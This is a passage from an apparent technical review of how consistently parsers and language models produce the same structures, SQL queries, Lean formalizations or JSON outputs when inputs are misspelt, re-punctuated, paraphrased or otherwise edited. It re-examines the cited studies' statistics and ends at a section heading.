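| Stanford Parser | 71.0%, 42.6%, 25.5% | 29.4%, 9.6%, 1.1% |
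| Link Grammar Parser | 40.4%, 22.3%, 8.5% | 22.0%, 20.2%, 3.2% |

Even the best parser changed its labelled analysis of about two in five sentences after a single typing error. Further errors had roughly the effect expected if each independently had the same chance of changing the analysis. C&C kept the same analysis for 60.8% of sentences after one misspelling, which would predict 37% after two and 22% after three. The actual figures were somewhat lower.

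The Stanford Parser kept the structure after one misspelling almost as often as the two leaders, but at least one label changed in more than half of those cases. Kakkonen suspected a weakness in how the parser ranks candidate trees or guesses the part of speech of unknown words. For a program that reads only the links, it would have been nearly as dependable as C&C on these sentences. The quiz rule from earlier, which looks for labels such as *obl*, would have failed much more often.

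C&C returned no analysis for the correct version in 23 of the 255 pairs with one misspelling, and Kakkonen counted all 23 as failures. Without those pairs, C&C's labelled score would be 66.8%.

Small differences in the table mean little. With three misspellings, StatCCG's lead over C&C comes from five sentences out of 94, and the Stanford Parser's 1.1% is a single sentence. All 443 sentences are also versions of the same 19 originals, an average of 23 each, so they provide far less independent evidence than 443 unrelated sentences would.

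Kakkonen noticed that the more accurate parsers also tended to be more robust, judging by accuracy figures from earlier publications. This pattern depends mainly on the Link Grammar Parser, which was by far the least accurate and came last overall on both measures. The Stanford Parser had a higher published accuracy than StatCCG (86.3 against 83.9 on a combined score of precision and recall) but a much lower labelled robustness score (19% against 44% over all the misspelt sentences). The accuracy figures also came from different test sets.

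Kakkonen's thesis from the previous year had included two more parsers. One of them was MINIPAR, which uses a hand-written grammar. Kakkonen found that it kept its labelled analysis in 33.2% of sentences with one misspelling and in only 1.1% of those with three.

### Missing and extra punctuation

Commas and full stops give a parser clues about where clauses begin and end. Søgaard and colleagues tested how much five English parsers depended on them by removing punctuation from newspaper text or inserting it at random, the two edits described earlier. Three of the parsers used neural networks, and two, TurboParser and MaltParser, were of an older type. One of the neural parsers was a later Stanford system than the one Kakkonen tested.

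The table gives labelled attachment scores, which exclude the punctuation marks' own links. In the last column, each position in a sentence had a 10% chance of gaining a comma and a 10% chance of gaining a full stop, so a 20-word sentence gained about four marks.

| Parser | Type | Normal text | No commas or full stops | Extra commas and full stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUParser | Neural | 91.8% | 86.9% | 79.4% |
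| KGraphs | Neural | 91.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% |
| Stanford | Neural | 87.0% | 81.6% | 68.8% |
| TurboParser | Older | 89.4% | 85.2% | 80.2% |
| MaltParser | Older | 85.8% | 80.5% | 67.5% |

Without punctuation, UUParser's error rate rose from 8.2% to 13.1%, a relative increase of 59.8%. The paper's text gives the increase as 67%, but its results table gives 0.598, which matches the scores.

Søgaard and colleagues conclude that neural parsers are more sensitive to punctuation than older ones. Removing punctuation did increase the neural parsers' errors by a larger proportion, between 42% and 60%, compared with just under 40% for the two older parsers. But the same number of new errors is a larger relative increase for a parser that made fewer errors to begin with. The older MaltParser lost 5.3 percentage points of accuracy, more than the neural parsers UUParser (4.9) and KGraphs (4.5).

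The loss in points is more informative about consistency. The gold links between words are the same in both versions, so a fall of 4.9 points means at least 4.9% of UUParser's links changed. The true share could be much higher, because the score stays the same when a corrected link offsets a new error or one wrong link replaces another.

With extra punctuation, the two parsers that can't produce crossing links, Stanford and MaltParser, did worst, losing over 18 points each. TurboParser lost only 9.2. Extra commas generally did more harm than extra full stops. Søgaard and colleagues found that four of the five parsers scored lower when commas were inserted at a rate of 5% and full stops at 1% than when the rates were swapped.

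They also trained a version of UUParser that ignored commas and full stops. It scored 89.8% in all conditions because the edits changed only what it ignored. This was two points below the standard version's score on normal text, but it was the best score of any parser whenever the punctuation was missing or heavily altered. Stronger regularisation, a set of training techniques that discourage a network from relying too much on particular cues, hardly helped.

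The advantage was less clear on real informal writing. Compared with the off-the-shelf parsers, the version without punctuation came first on only two of the four text types, user reviews and discussions of football, although Søgaard and colleagues present it as better than the standard parsers on informal writing too. The standard UUParser was slightly better on questions and answers from the web, and TurboParser was best on Twitter posts.

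### Changing the year

Changing the year in a sentence is a much milder edit than adding a misspelling or a stray comma. Kalpakchi and Boye tested the pretrained parsers of Stanza, a widely used toolkit, on one treebank each for English, Swedish, Russian and Ukrainian. They substituted 50 new numbers into each original sentence, which produced over 100,000 edited versions.

They asked five questions:

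1. In how many batches does the parser get every version right?
2. How many versions in a batch does it get right on average?
3. When it gets the original wrong, how often does the whole batch contain the same error?
4. When the errors differ, how many error clusters are there?
5. How similar are the trees in different clusters?

They answered the first two questions separately for originals the parser got right and those it got wrong. Few trees met their strict standard of correctness, which also required correct tags and features. In the English training data, the parser got 23.8% of the originals and 24.1% of the edited versions right. In Swedish, the rate fell from 71.7% to 66.7%, the largest drop in any of the training sets.

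The small rise in English accuracy includes both losses and gains. Kalpakchi and Boye's averages imply that the parser got about 53 edited versions wrong where it had got the original right, and about 92 right where it had got the original wrong. In Swedish, it got about 375 newly wrong and about 100 newly right. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the English parser did slightly better when the year was changed.

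The table shows how often the trees changed. Its last two columns treat originals that the parser got right and wrong separately.

| Language and data | Originals | Right originals with at least one wrong version | Wrong originals with differing trees in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, training | 223 | 4 of 53 (8%) | 69 of 170 (41%) |
| English, development | 14 | 0 of 1 | 9 of 13 (69%) |
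| Swedish, training | 106 | 24 of 76 (32%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Swedish, development | 5 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Russian, training | 1,395 | 19 of 360 (5%) | 175 of 1,035 (17%) |
| Russian, development | 265 | 5 of 53 (9%) | 39 of 212 (18%) |
| Ukrainian, training | 102 | 3 of 27 (11%) | 23 of 75 (31%) |
| Ukrainian, development | 28 | 0 of 2 | 15 of 26 (58%) |

The parser could therefore get the original right and still fail when the year changed. This was especially common in Swedish, where it failed on at least one version of almost a third of the sentences that it had parsed correctly. In one Swedish batch, it parsed the original correctly but none of the 50 versions. Most batches with a correctly parsed original were unaffected, though, and their median was 50 correct versions out of 50 in all four training sets.

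When the parser got the original sentence wrong, changing the year seldom corrected the error. For these sentences, it got an average of 0.5 of the 50 versions right in English, 0.2 in Russian and almost none in Ukrainian. Swedish was again less stable, with an average of 3.4. Striking exceptions included a Swedish sentence that the parser got wrong with its original number but right with 42 of the replacements.

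Batches with differing errors most often contained two clusters, which a developer might handle by writing a second rule, as in the quiz example. The worst batches had seven clusters in the English training data, eight in the Ukrainian data and ten in the English development data.

### Is the inconsistency 44% or 22%?

Kalpakchi and Boye report that an average of about 44% of the batches with wrongly parsed originals had inconsistent errors. This is the unweighted average of the eight percentages in the last column, so the four Swedish development batches count as much as the 1,035 Russian training batches. Pooling all the batches gives 347 of 1,565, or 22%.

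The lower figure mostly reflects Russian, which supplies 80% of the batches. Without Russian, 133 of 318 batches (42%) were inconsistent. Neither overall figure is a good estimate for a particular language.

The Russian parser may have been more consistent because its treebank has 1,420 training sentences with a suitable number, compared with 235 in the English treebank. But the Ukrainian treebank has only 103, and the Ukrainian parser was still more consistent than the English one on its training data, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation.

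Most of the sentences came from the parsers' training data, where one would expect parsers to be more stable than on new text. The development sets, which developers hold back from training and use to tune a parser, should give more realistic results, but three of the four contained only 5 to 29 suitable sentences. For English, the 95% confidence interval around the 69% in the table runs from about 42% to 87%.

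In three of the four languages, a larger share of development batches than of training batches was inconsistent. Across those three languages, 27 of 43 development batches (63%) were inconsistent, compared with 106 of 275 training batches (39%), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The training results for these languages therefore probably overstate how consistent the parsers would be on new text. Kalpakchi and Boye considered the inconsistency similar in the training and development data, but this is true only of the fourth language, Russian.

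Kalpakchi and Boye's figures also leave out one kind of inconsistency. Stanza splits a text into sentences before parsing it, and in 44 cases, 31 of them Swedish, changing the number made it split a sentence it had previously kept whole. A split sentence would affect a program that uses the trees at least as badly as a wrong link would. These cases were too few to change the overall picture, but they made up 14 of the 250 versions in the Swedish development data.

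### Edits chosen to make a parser fail

The replacement years were random. An adversarial test instead looks for edits that cause errors, and the same parser can fail far more often in such a test.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, trained a neural network to rewrite sentences so that the biaffine parser would get them wrong. They had no gold trees for the rewritten sentences, so they used two other parsers as judges. If *A* is the parser under attack and *B* and *C* are the judges, the network earned a reward that increased with

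similarity(*B*, *C*) − similarity(*A*, *B*) − similarity(*A*, *C*)

The reward was therefore highest when the judges agreed with each other and disagreed with the biaffine parser. The network was also rewarded for fluent sentences and for staying close to the original meaning. After training, it could produce new sentences without running any of the parsers.

Han and colleagues measured success only on sentences for which both judges produced the same tree, comparing heads and ignoring labels. The biaffine parser disagreed with the judges on 89.0% of the rewritten sentences, and on 67.4% when a simpler method replaced single words.

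For comparison, the biaffine parser also disagreed with the judges on 40.7% of the original sentences. The judges made mistakes too, since trained volunteers who checked 50 of the rewritten sentences found a parsing error in only 72% of them. The volunteers also rated the rewritten sentences as less fluent than the originals (3.84 out of 5 compared with 4.64), so some of the new errors may have come from clumsy English.

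The 89% can't be set beside Kalpakchi and Boye's 22% or 44% as if both measured the same thing. A random test estimates how often a typical edit changes the output, whereas an adversarial test estimates how often a search can find an edit that causes an error. If each edit had an independent probability *p* of causing an error, a search that tried *k* edits would succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

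With *p* = 2%, the search would succeed 64% of the time with 50 attempts and 98% of the time with 200, although the parser would be equally reliable in both cases.

Real errors aren't independent, but the year experiment shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Among the Swedish training sentences that the parser originally got right, it failed on about 10% of the edited versions, but 32% of the sentences had at least one version on which it failed. In English, the figures were 2% and 8%. The 8% is far below the 64% expected from independent errors because most of the failures occurred in the same few sentences.

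The edits also had different aims. Han and colleagues let their network change a sentence's length and grammar because they were looking for parsing errors rather than changes in the tree. They warn that even a small edit can change the correct tree. When "I am a writer" becomes "I fire a writer", *fire* becomes the main verb and *writer* its object, so a parser should return a different tree. The test therefore measures correctness on difficult new sentences, and a perfectly consistent parser could still fail it.

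Adversarial tests are better when someone may be trying to mislead a parser, or when even a rare failure would be serious. A random sample of realistic edits is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many history texts will cause problems.

### Nonsense words

Another test replaces most of the vocabulary with invented words to check whether a parser can rely on grammar alone. The results are called Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes how to make them from the test sentences of an English UD treebank. A program takes one-syllable pseudowords from a database of more than 358,000, adds endings according to hand-written rules, and substitutes them for real words with the same detailed part-of-speech tag. The original tree serves as the gold tree for the new sentence.

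That study used the sentences to test probes, small programs meant to extract syntactic structure from the inner workings of a language model. Its method closely follows one that Kasai and Frank applied to parsers in 2019.

Keeping the original tree is reasonable when word order and endings determine the structure, as in the invented sentence "The dax blicked the wug", where the subject and object are clear. But attachment in English often depends on knowledge of the world. In "She ate the pizza with a fork", the phrase "with a fork" modifies "ate", while in "She ate the pizza with olives", "with olives" modifies "the pizza". If both sentences become "She blicked the dax with a wug", the information needed to choose between the two trees is gone, so a changed tree may not be a parser error.

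Another method is to shuffle real words instead of inventing new ones. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) swaps each noun, verb, adjective or adverb with another that has the same detailed part-of-speech tag, and keeps all the function words. A plural noun is therefore replaced by another plural noun, which preserves agreement. The paper uses this method to study how well language models handle structure, but doesn't test the trees that parsers produce.

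The method keeps the words familiar, but a replacement may not fit the original dependency tree. *Left* and *slept* are both past-tense verbs and can have the same tag, yet changing "She left Paris" to "She slept Paris" leaves a sentence with no sensible analysis in which *Paris* is the object. A test of parsers would therefore also have to match verbs by the kinds of object they allow. Mistakes by the program that assigns the tags can also put a noun in the place of a verb.

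### Newer parsers and language models

Chen, Breitbarth and colleagues (2024), in *Syntactic Language Change in English and German*, also tested six parsers on misspellings, including Stanza and a biaffine parser. They wanted to analyse more than a century of parliamentary debates and needed to know whether old spellings and scanning errors would distort the parse trees. In one test on German sentences, they replaced modern spellings of 23 words with historical ones, such as *daß* for *dass*. In another, they replaced up to half the characters in one or two words of each sentence with random ones.

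Chen and colleagues describe the parsers as robust, reporting that labelled attachment scores fell by less than 0.07 percentage points with historical spellings and by at most about 0.12 points with the most severe random errors. The second figure seems too small to be correct. At the most severe level, the test damaged 4,000 words in 2,000 sentences. If the sentences averaged 20 words, a fall of 0.12 points would mean only about 48 more wrong links among 40,000. The figures may be fractions rather than percentage points, in which case the worst loss was about 12 points, or slightly more than one new error for each damaged word. That would be easier to reconcile with Kakkonen's results, although those came from older parsers and another language.

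The biaffine parser was least affected by both kinds of error, whichever unit is right. But these are again changes in accuracy, so they don't directly measure how many trees stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues also found that a parser's output isn't always a tree. TowerParse, one of the most accurate of the six, produced 440 cases of a sentence with more than one root and 1,498 cycles, in which a chain of links leads from a word back to itself.

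The same problem arises with a language model that writes a dependency tree as text, since nothing forces it to give every word exactly one head. The model may also split two versions of a sentence into words differently. A test that changes only the year would need repeated runs to allow for random variation. Kalpakchi and Boye's figures come from the 2021 version of a single toolkit and can't replace such a test.

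## How consistent are systems that produce queries, logic or JSON?

Most tests of semantic parsers measure how far accuracy falls after an edit to the input, and few compare the outputs with each other. The newest parsing models named in the studies below, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from the first half of 2026, so the percentages don't describe the best models of December 2026.

### Earlier neural parsers

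In 2021, Huang and colleagues tested three neural parsers on edited questions about jobs, geography and flights. On geography questions, one parser, Coarse2Fine, lost little accuracy when a function word was inserted (87.6% to 85.2%) but much more when one was deleted (85.7% to 72.6%). Changing the word order lowered its accuracy most, from 90.8% to 48.9%. The starting figures differ because each edit has its own set of test questions. Answers had to match the gold formula exactly, so a correct formula in another form counted as an error.

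*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains about 15,000 pairs of original and edited inputs, built from the SQL benchmark Spider. Three of its 17 kinds of edit change the database, nine reword the question, and five change what the question asks for, which should change the query in a known way. The most robust parser's performance fell by 14.0% overall and by 50.7% on the hardest edit. For example, the parser Picard wrote a correct query for the three youngest winners of a tournament but not for the eight youngest.

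Chang and colleagues found that even among paraphrases written by people, in this case crowd workers, only 270 of 500 preserved the meaning. One paraphrase they accepted turns a request for all airlines with at least ten flights into a request for the number of such airlines, which needs a different query.

### How often does the structure of a query change?

Zhou and colleagues, whose canonical form for SQL appeared earlier, compared outputs directly. They reworded each of 200 Spider questions several times and checked the paraphrases by hand. In a separate test, they kept the question the same and changed the order of the tables or columns in the schema. Each model generated ten queries per input, at a temperature of 1.0 where the provider allowed it. They took the most frequent canonical form among the ten as the majority structure for that input.

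The table shows how often the majority structure for an edited input differed from the one for the original, and how many questions had at least one such difference.

| Model | Paraphrases: versions changed | Paraphrases: questions affected | Reordered schemas: versions changed | Reordered schemas: questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 62.2% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.2% | 77.0% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
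| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.0% | 51.5% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.9% | 36.5% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 17.9% | 36.5% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 39.5% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.9% | 19.5% | 4.3% | 6.5% |

The share of affected questions grows with the number of paraphrases per question, so the share of changed versions is better for comparing with other studies.

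The two Claude models have identical results on every measure in both tests, but they differed when they answered unchanged questions repeatedly, with Sonnet averaging 1.24 structures per question and Opus 0.78. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is safer to treat the two rows as one result.

### How much of the change is sampling noise?

Zhou and colleagues drew only one batch of ten queries per input, so they could not measure how often the majority structure would change without an edit. Chance alone could change it often. GPT-5-mini's most frequent structure made up an average of 65% of its queries on unchanged questions, and if two structures were split 60–40, two batches of ten would have different majorities 39% of the time.

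The schema test gives a rough upper limit on this noise, assuming that two batches agree at least as often when the input is identical as when the schema order differs. The noise rate for GPT-5-mini is then at most 50.0%, so wording accounts for at least 12.2 of the 62.2 percentage points. For Gemini 3 Pro, wording accounts for at least 3.6 of the 7.9 points. These are minimums because reordering the schema probably has some effect of its own.

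Another problem is that the analysis program couldn't parse some queries. Gemini 3 Pro averaged only 0.845 structures per question on the full set of 1,034 questions. Since a question with at least one parsed query has at least one structure, the program parsed none of the ten queries for at least 15.5% of the questions, although 84.2% of all the model's queries returned the right result. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of questions with no parsed queries was at least 37.7%. The definition of a majority structure doesn't cover such questions. If the program treated two inputs without parsed queries as agreeing, these models would look more consistent than they are.

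### Different queries with the right answer

Queries can differ in structure and still return the right result. For 35.1% of the 1,034 questions, at least eight of GPT-5-mini's ten queries were correct, and those correct queries had more than one structure. The figure was 25.0% for GPT-4.1-mini and 13.9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Some of these queries are equivalent on every database. For example, joining a table of singers to a table of concerts returns the same rows whichever table comes first. The canonical form doesn't sort joined tables, so the two orders count as different structures.

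Other queries agree only on the database used for the test. One question asks for the names and identifiers of all countries with at least one car maker. A correct query groups the car makers by country. Without the grouping, a query returns one row per car maker, so a country with three makers appears three times. Zhou and colleagues' database exposes this error, but on a database with no more than one maker per country, both queries would return the same rows and pass. In *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of more than 100 papers and other resources, Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) also warn that different queries can match by coincidence on a small database.

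The 90% for GPT-5-mini therefore doesn't measure how often answers conflict. It matters to an engineer who has to review the queries, but someone who only reads the results would need to know how often the results changed, which the paraphrase test doesn't report.

### Accuracy on paraphrased questions

Safarzadeh and colleagues took 1,000 Spider questions, with ten machine-written paraphrases of each, and measured how often the resulting queries returned the right rows. They compared each query's results only with the gold results, not with those of the other paraphrases.

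| Model | Original questions | Paraphrases | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 65.2% | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% | 20.4 |

A change in average accuracy doesn't measure consistency, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy could have dropped 12.2 points because 22.2% of its answers became wrong and 10% became right.

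Another of their tests makes it possible to recover the correctness agreement. They asked GPT-4o-mini to write ten queries for the same question and, separately, one query for each of ten paraphrases. They then reported Pass@1, the chance that one query is right, and Pass@2, the chance that at least one of two is right. If *a* is the probability that both queries in a pair are right and *b* the probability that exactly one is, then

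Pass@1 = *a* + *b*/2 and Pass@2 = *a* + *b*, so *b* = 2 × (Pass@2 − Pass@1)

| Test of GPT-4o-mini | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Exactly one right | Correctness agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question repeated | 76.0% | 78.6% | 5.2% | 0.948 |
| Different paraphrases | 67.1% | 76.5% | 18.8% | 0.812 |

Two queries generated from different paraphrases of a question were more than three times as likely to differ in correctness as two generated from the same wording. If both tests used the same temperature, random variation between runs can't explain the gap. The lower accuracy on paraphrases can't explain it either. Differences within a batch account for about 14% of the variance in correctness when the question is repeated and 43% when it is paraphrased.

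Faulty paraphrases may still explain part of it. Safarzadeh and colleagues suggest an error margin of (1 − *CS*) × accuracy, where *CS* scores how well the paraphrases preserve the original meaning. With the average embedding similarity for Spider, 0.81, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on paraphrases could be between 53% and 78%, which includes its original accuracy. The margin is crude, because a similarity of 0.81 doesn't mean that 19% of the paraphrases are wrong, but it shows how much the result depends on paraphrase quality.

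Each model in the table also wrote its own paraphrases. Llama 3.1 8B may have lost 20 points partly because it wrote worse questions than the larger models did, so the table can't show that small models are less robust.

The effect also varied between benchmarks. On BIRD, which has larger databases, Llama 3.3 70B did about equally well on originals and paraphrases when the query needed no joins (59.5% and 59.7%). Its score on paraphrases was 4.3 points lower than on originals with one join and 1.8 points higher with two. On FIBEN, a set of financial questions with about four joins per query, any difference was within the margin of error.

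*QO-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about dated events, also found no clear effect from heavily rewording 90 questions. Recall, the share of correct items that a system found, rose by 0.7 points for one system and 2.7 for another, which is within the variation between runs. These averages can hide changes in individual answers. A third system builds its SQL from a typed specification of the question, not from its wording, so rewording can't change its queries.

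### The same data in different tables

A database designer can store the same facts in many ways. A video site might put all its accounts in one table with a column for account type, or give streamers and subscribers separate tables. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) generated ten such schemas for a social media site. They started from an entity-relationship model, which describes the things in the database and how they relate, and filled every schema with the same data. They did the same for a shop.

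For each domain, four language models wrote a query for every combination of 15 questions and ten schemas. The correct queries differ from schema to schema, but their results should be the same. The table shows how often the results for two schemas matched.

| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

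The social media test used Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. The retail test used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its questions were also less ambiguous, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models.

Many mismatches occurred because a model misunderstood what a table contained. Some schemas keep live streams in the same table as other live content. In one of them, Claude counted clips per live stream without filtering by type, which added about 2,000 records to the result. In another case, a model looked for creators in the table of streamers, who are only one kind of creator, and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

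Some mismatches are not errors. When the question was how many clips came from each live stream, one query listed streams with zero clips and another omitted them, and both are defensible readings of the question.

If each retail question has only one correct result, the error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. This gives a minimum error rate of 15% for GPT-5.4 and 26% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, without using any gold queries. False mismatches would lower these minimums. Kanchinadam and colleagues converted all values to text before comparing them, so 12.5 and 12.50 would count as different. They also used only one set of data, on which wrong queries can agree by coincidence, and this would make the measured disagreement too low.

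The study had no control for random variation. Agreement within each schema was almost perfect, but only because the study compared each query with itself. In one example, the relevant tables had the same structure in two schemas, yet DeepSeek wrote a correct query for one and a wrong query for the other. Kanchinadam and colleagues classify this as a logic error, but a second run on the same schema might have produced the same difference.

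Supplying the entity-relationship model and a description of the design choices reduced disagreement considerably. In the retail test, the average across the four models fell from about 28% to about 10%. Some of the remaining disagreements were clear errors. When asked which clothes go with the most accessories, one model counted five accessories for an item under one schema and four under another, although the data were identical.

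Two related tests measure only correctness. *SQLMorph* (September 2026) gives tables and columns less natural names, updates the gold query to match and reports the change in accuracy. *UniQL* (2026) asks for the same query in 16 dialects of SQL, the variants that different database systems use. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got an average of 8.74 dialects right per question, and all 16 right for 20.1% of questions. When it was right in SQLite, it was also right in the other 15 dialects 33.7% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5-mini. A change of dialect should change the text of the query, so these figures measure whether a model can express the same request under different rules.

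### Mathematics in formal languages

Autoformalization means translating ordinary mathematical text into a language a computer can check, such as Lean 4 or Isabelle. An output that breaks the language's rules doesn't compile, meaning the checker rejects it.

*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) found that paraphrases could help as well as harm. On undergraduate mathematics in Lean 4, the share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts that compiled rose from 37.5% to 47.2% when it worked from its own paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 9.7% to 7.0% with the same paraphrases. The paraphrases came from the formal statements, so they may have resembled the target language more than the original text did. A statement that compiles can also mean something quite different from the original theorem.

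Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, used more controlled edits. They wrote 60 fixed rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and left all formulas unchanged. To check repeatability, they sent each GPT model 50 pairs of identical requests. The outputs in each pair were identical, so random variation is an unlikely explanation for their results. They counted two outputs as consistent if a program could prove each from the other.

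Feng and colleagues report that between 19% and 56% of pairs were consistent, depending on the model and data set. For the four frontier models, these figures conflict with the paper's definition of consistency, which counts a pair as inconsistent if either output doesn't compile. Both outputs compiled in only 7% to 21% of these models' pairs, so their consistency can't have exceeded 21%.

Their compile rates tell us more. On the undergraduate problems, GPT-5.4's output compiled for 11.7% of the originals, for 11.4% of the paraphrases and for both in 9.7% of the pairs. The paraphrase therefore changed whether the output compiled in

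11.7% + 11.4% − 2 × 9.7% = 3.7%

of the pairs. For the four frontier models and two data sets, this figure ranges from 2.7% to 10.7%. In most pairs, neither output compiled. The study counts such a pair as inconsistent even if both outputs contain the same mistake, for instance the invented name `SimpleGroup` in place of Lean's `IsSimpleGroup`. When both outputs did compile, they were usually equivalent. The results are thus mainly evidence that the models wrote poor Lean code, and only weak evidence that paraphrases changed it.

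Tests on translating whole proofs can also check whether the output changes when it should. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, altered single numbers, symbols or steps, even when this made the proof wrong. For example, if a proof goes from 2*x* + 3 = 17 to 2*x* = 14, they might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16 so that the checker can find the mistake, but the seven models they tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, often restored the original content. The correctness of the models' translations also varied when a paraphrase left the mathematics unchanged.

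A model that restores the 14 hides the student's error in its translation, which is a serious failure for someone who wants to check the student's proof. The model would still pass a test that only rewarded unchanged outputs, because it produces the same output for both proofs.

### Does asking for JSON change the answer?

Asking a model for JSON can change the content of its answer, when it should change only the form. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compares ways of asking two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, to solve hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 60% when it reasoned in ordinary text and 51% when the provider's software required valid JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. Its accuracy fell to 34% when the instructions described a detailed JSON format in 1,774 characters. GPT-4o scored 56%, 51% and 40% under the same three conditions.

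*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) examines questions with no single right answer, such as a request to pick a word. When asked to answer in JSON, the models chose common answers slightly more often. The average surprisal, which is lower for more common answers, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models showed a clear change when considered individually, all towards the most common answer. Asking for XML had a similar effect, but asking for YAML or CSV did not.

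A consistency test should therefore keep the requested format fixed while varying the text. Otherwise, a difference between two records might come from the format. This problem is likely to be worst for fields that the text doesn't specify, because the model has to guess them.

### Models that answer questions

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 language models released up to 2025, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions reworded with synonyms or a new sentence structure. The models answered the questions instead of parsing them. Synonyms lowered scores more than new structures did on all three benchmarks. On MMLU, scores fell by 7.72 percentage points with synonyms and 1.64 with new structures. On SQuAD, the average word-overlap F1 score fell by 3.38 and 2.72 points, respectively. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases scored out of 50, the drops were 1.25 and 0.54 points.

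They compared rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The 23 models form 253 pairs, and if there are no ties, the share of pairs that change order is (1 − *τ*)/2.

| Benchmark | *τ* with synonyms | Pairs reversed | *τ* with new structure | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 3.5% | 0.87 | 6.5% |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | 5.5% | 0.87 | 6.5% |

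MMLU had the largest drop in accuracy but the most stable ranking of models. Most of the stronger models lost between 8 and 10 points after synonym edits. The loss could be this uniform because the edits damaged some of the questions, as in the Maslow example, or because all the models share a weakness.

Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU (the correlation with size was 0.84), but this doesn't show that they are less robust. The smallest model scored 13.3% and the second weakest 25.7%, about the level of guessing among four options, so their accuracy had little room to fall. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

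### Are the tests too strict?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring, which can mark a right answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form. They tested seven models, the newest from April 2025, on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under different instructions when the score depended on the probabilities it gave to the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. With the judge, the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made almost no difference on a mathematics benchmark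 whose scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

This is strong evidence about averages, but individual answers varied more. When people checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, correctness changed at least once across the 12 versions for 27% of the questions, and for 48% of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A user who asks a GPQA question only once may well get an answer that depends on the wording, although Hua and colleagues take these figures as a sign that wording matters little.

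The objection applies to the other studies to different degrees, and most strongly to the structural changes in SQL, since many of the new structures return the right answer. Kostić and colleagues' SQuAD results include both strict and lenient scores, which allows a direct check. After synonym edits, GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 points on exact match but only 1.6 on a measure of similar meaning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2.9 and 1.2. Lenient scoring removes more than half of the loss, but not all of it.

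Rigid scoring explains less of the SQL2NL results and the disagreements between schemas, because both studies compared the rows a query returned rather than the query's text. An extra column could still make a right answer look wrong, so Kanchinadam and colleagues told the models to return only the columns needed to identify each answer. Without that instruction, the results differed too often to compare.

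Strictness can also be a real requirement for parsers. A program that requires a JSON record would reject Qwen2.5's list without brackets, even if a lenient judge would accept it.

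## Why does output change, and can systems be made more consistent?

An edit can change a parser's output because the parser relies on the words or marks it changes, or because the edit affects an earlier step, such as splitting the text into sentences. Researchers have tested the role of punctuation by removing it from training, but the role of rare years is still a conjecture, and the evidence on memorised test questions is correlational.

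### Rare years

Kalpakchi and Boye suggest that a parser trained on treebanks full of nineteenth- and twentieth-century dates may handle other years less well. They did not count the years in the treebanks or compare errors by century.

Their list of ten clusters allows a rough check. The parser clearly reacted to the digits, because similar numbers often led to the same tree. One cluster contains 1844, 1872 and 1883, and six of the eight trees in the largest cluster have a year in the 1700s. But 1964 and 1967, the only twentieth-century numbers in the list, share a cluster with 1308, 1404, 1413 and 1415, and the parser got them wrong too. This is only one batch, and a proper test would count how often each century occurs in the training text and check whether errors increase as the count falls.

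### Punctuation as a cue

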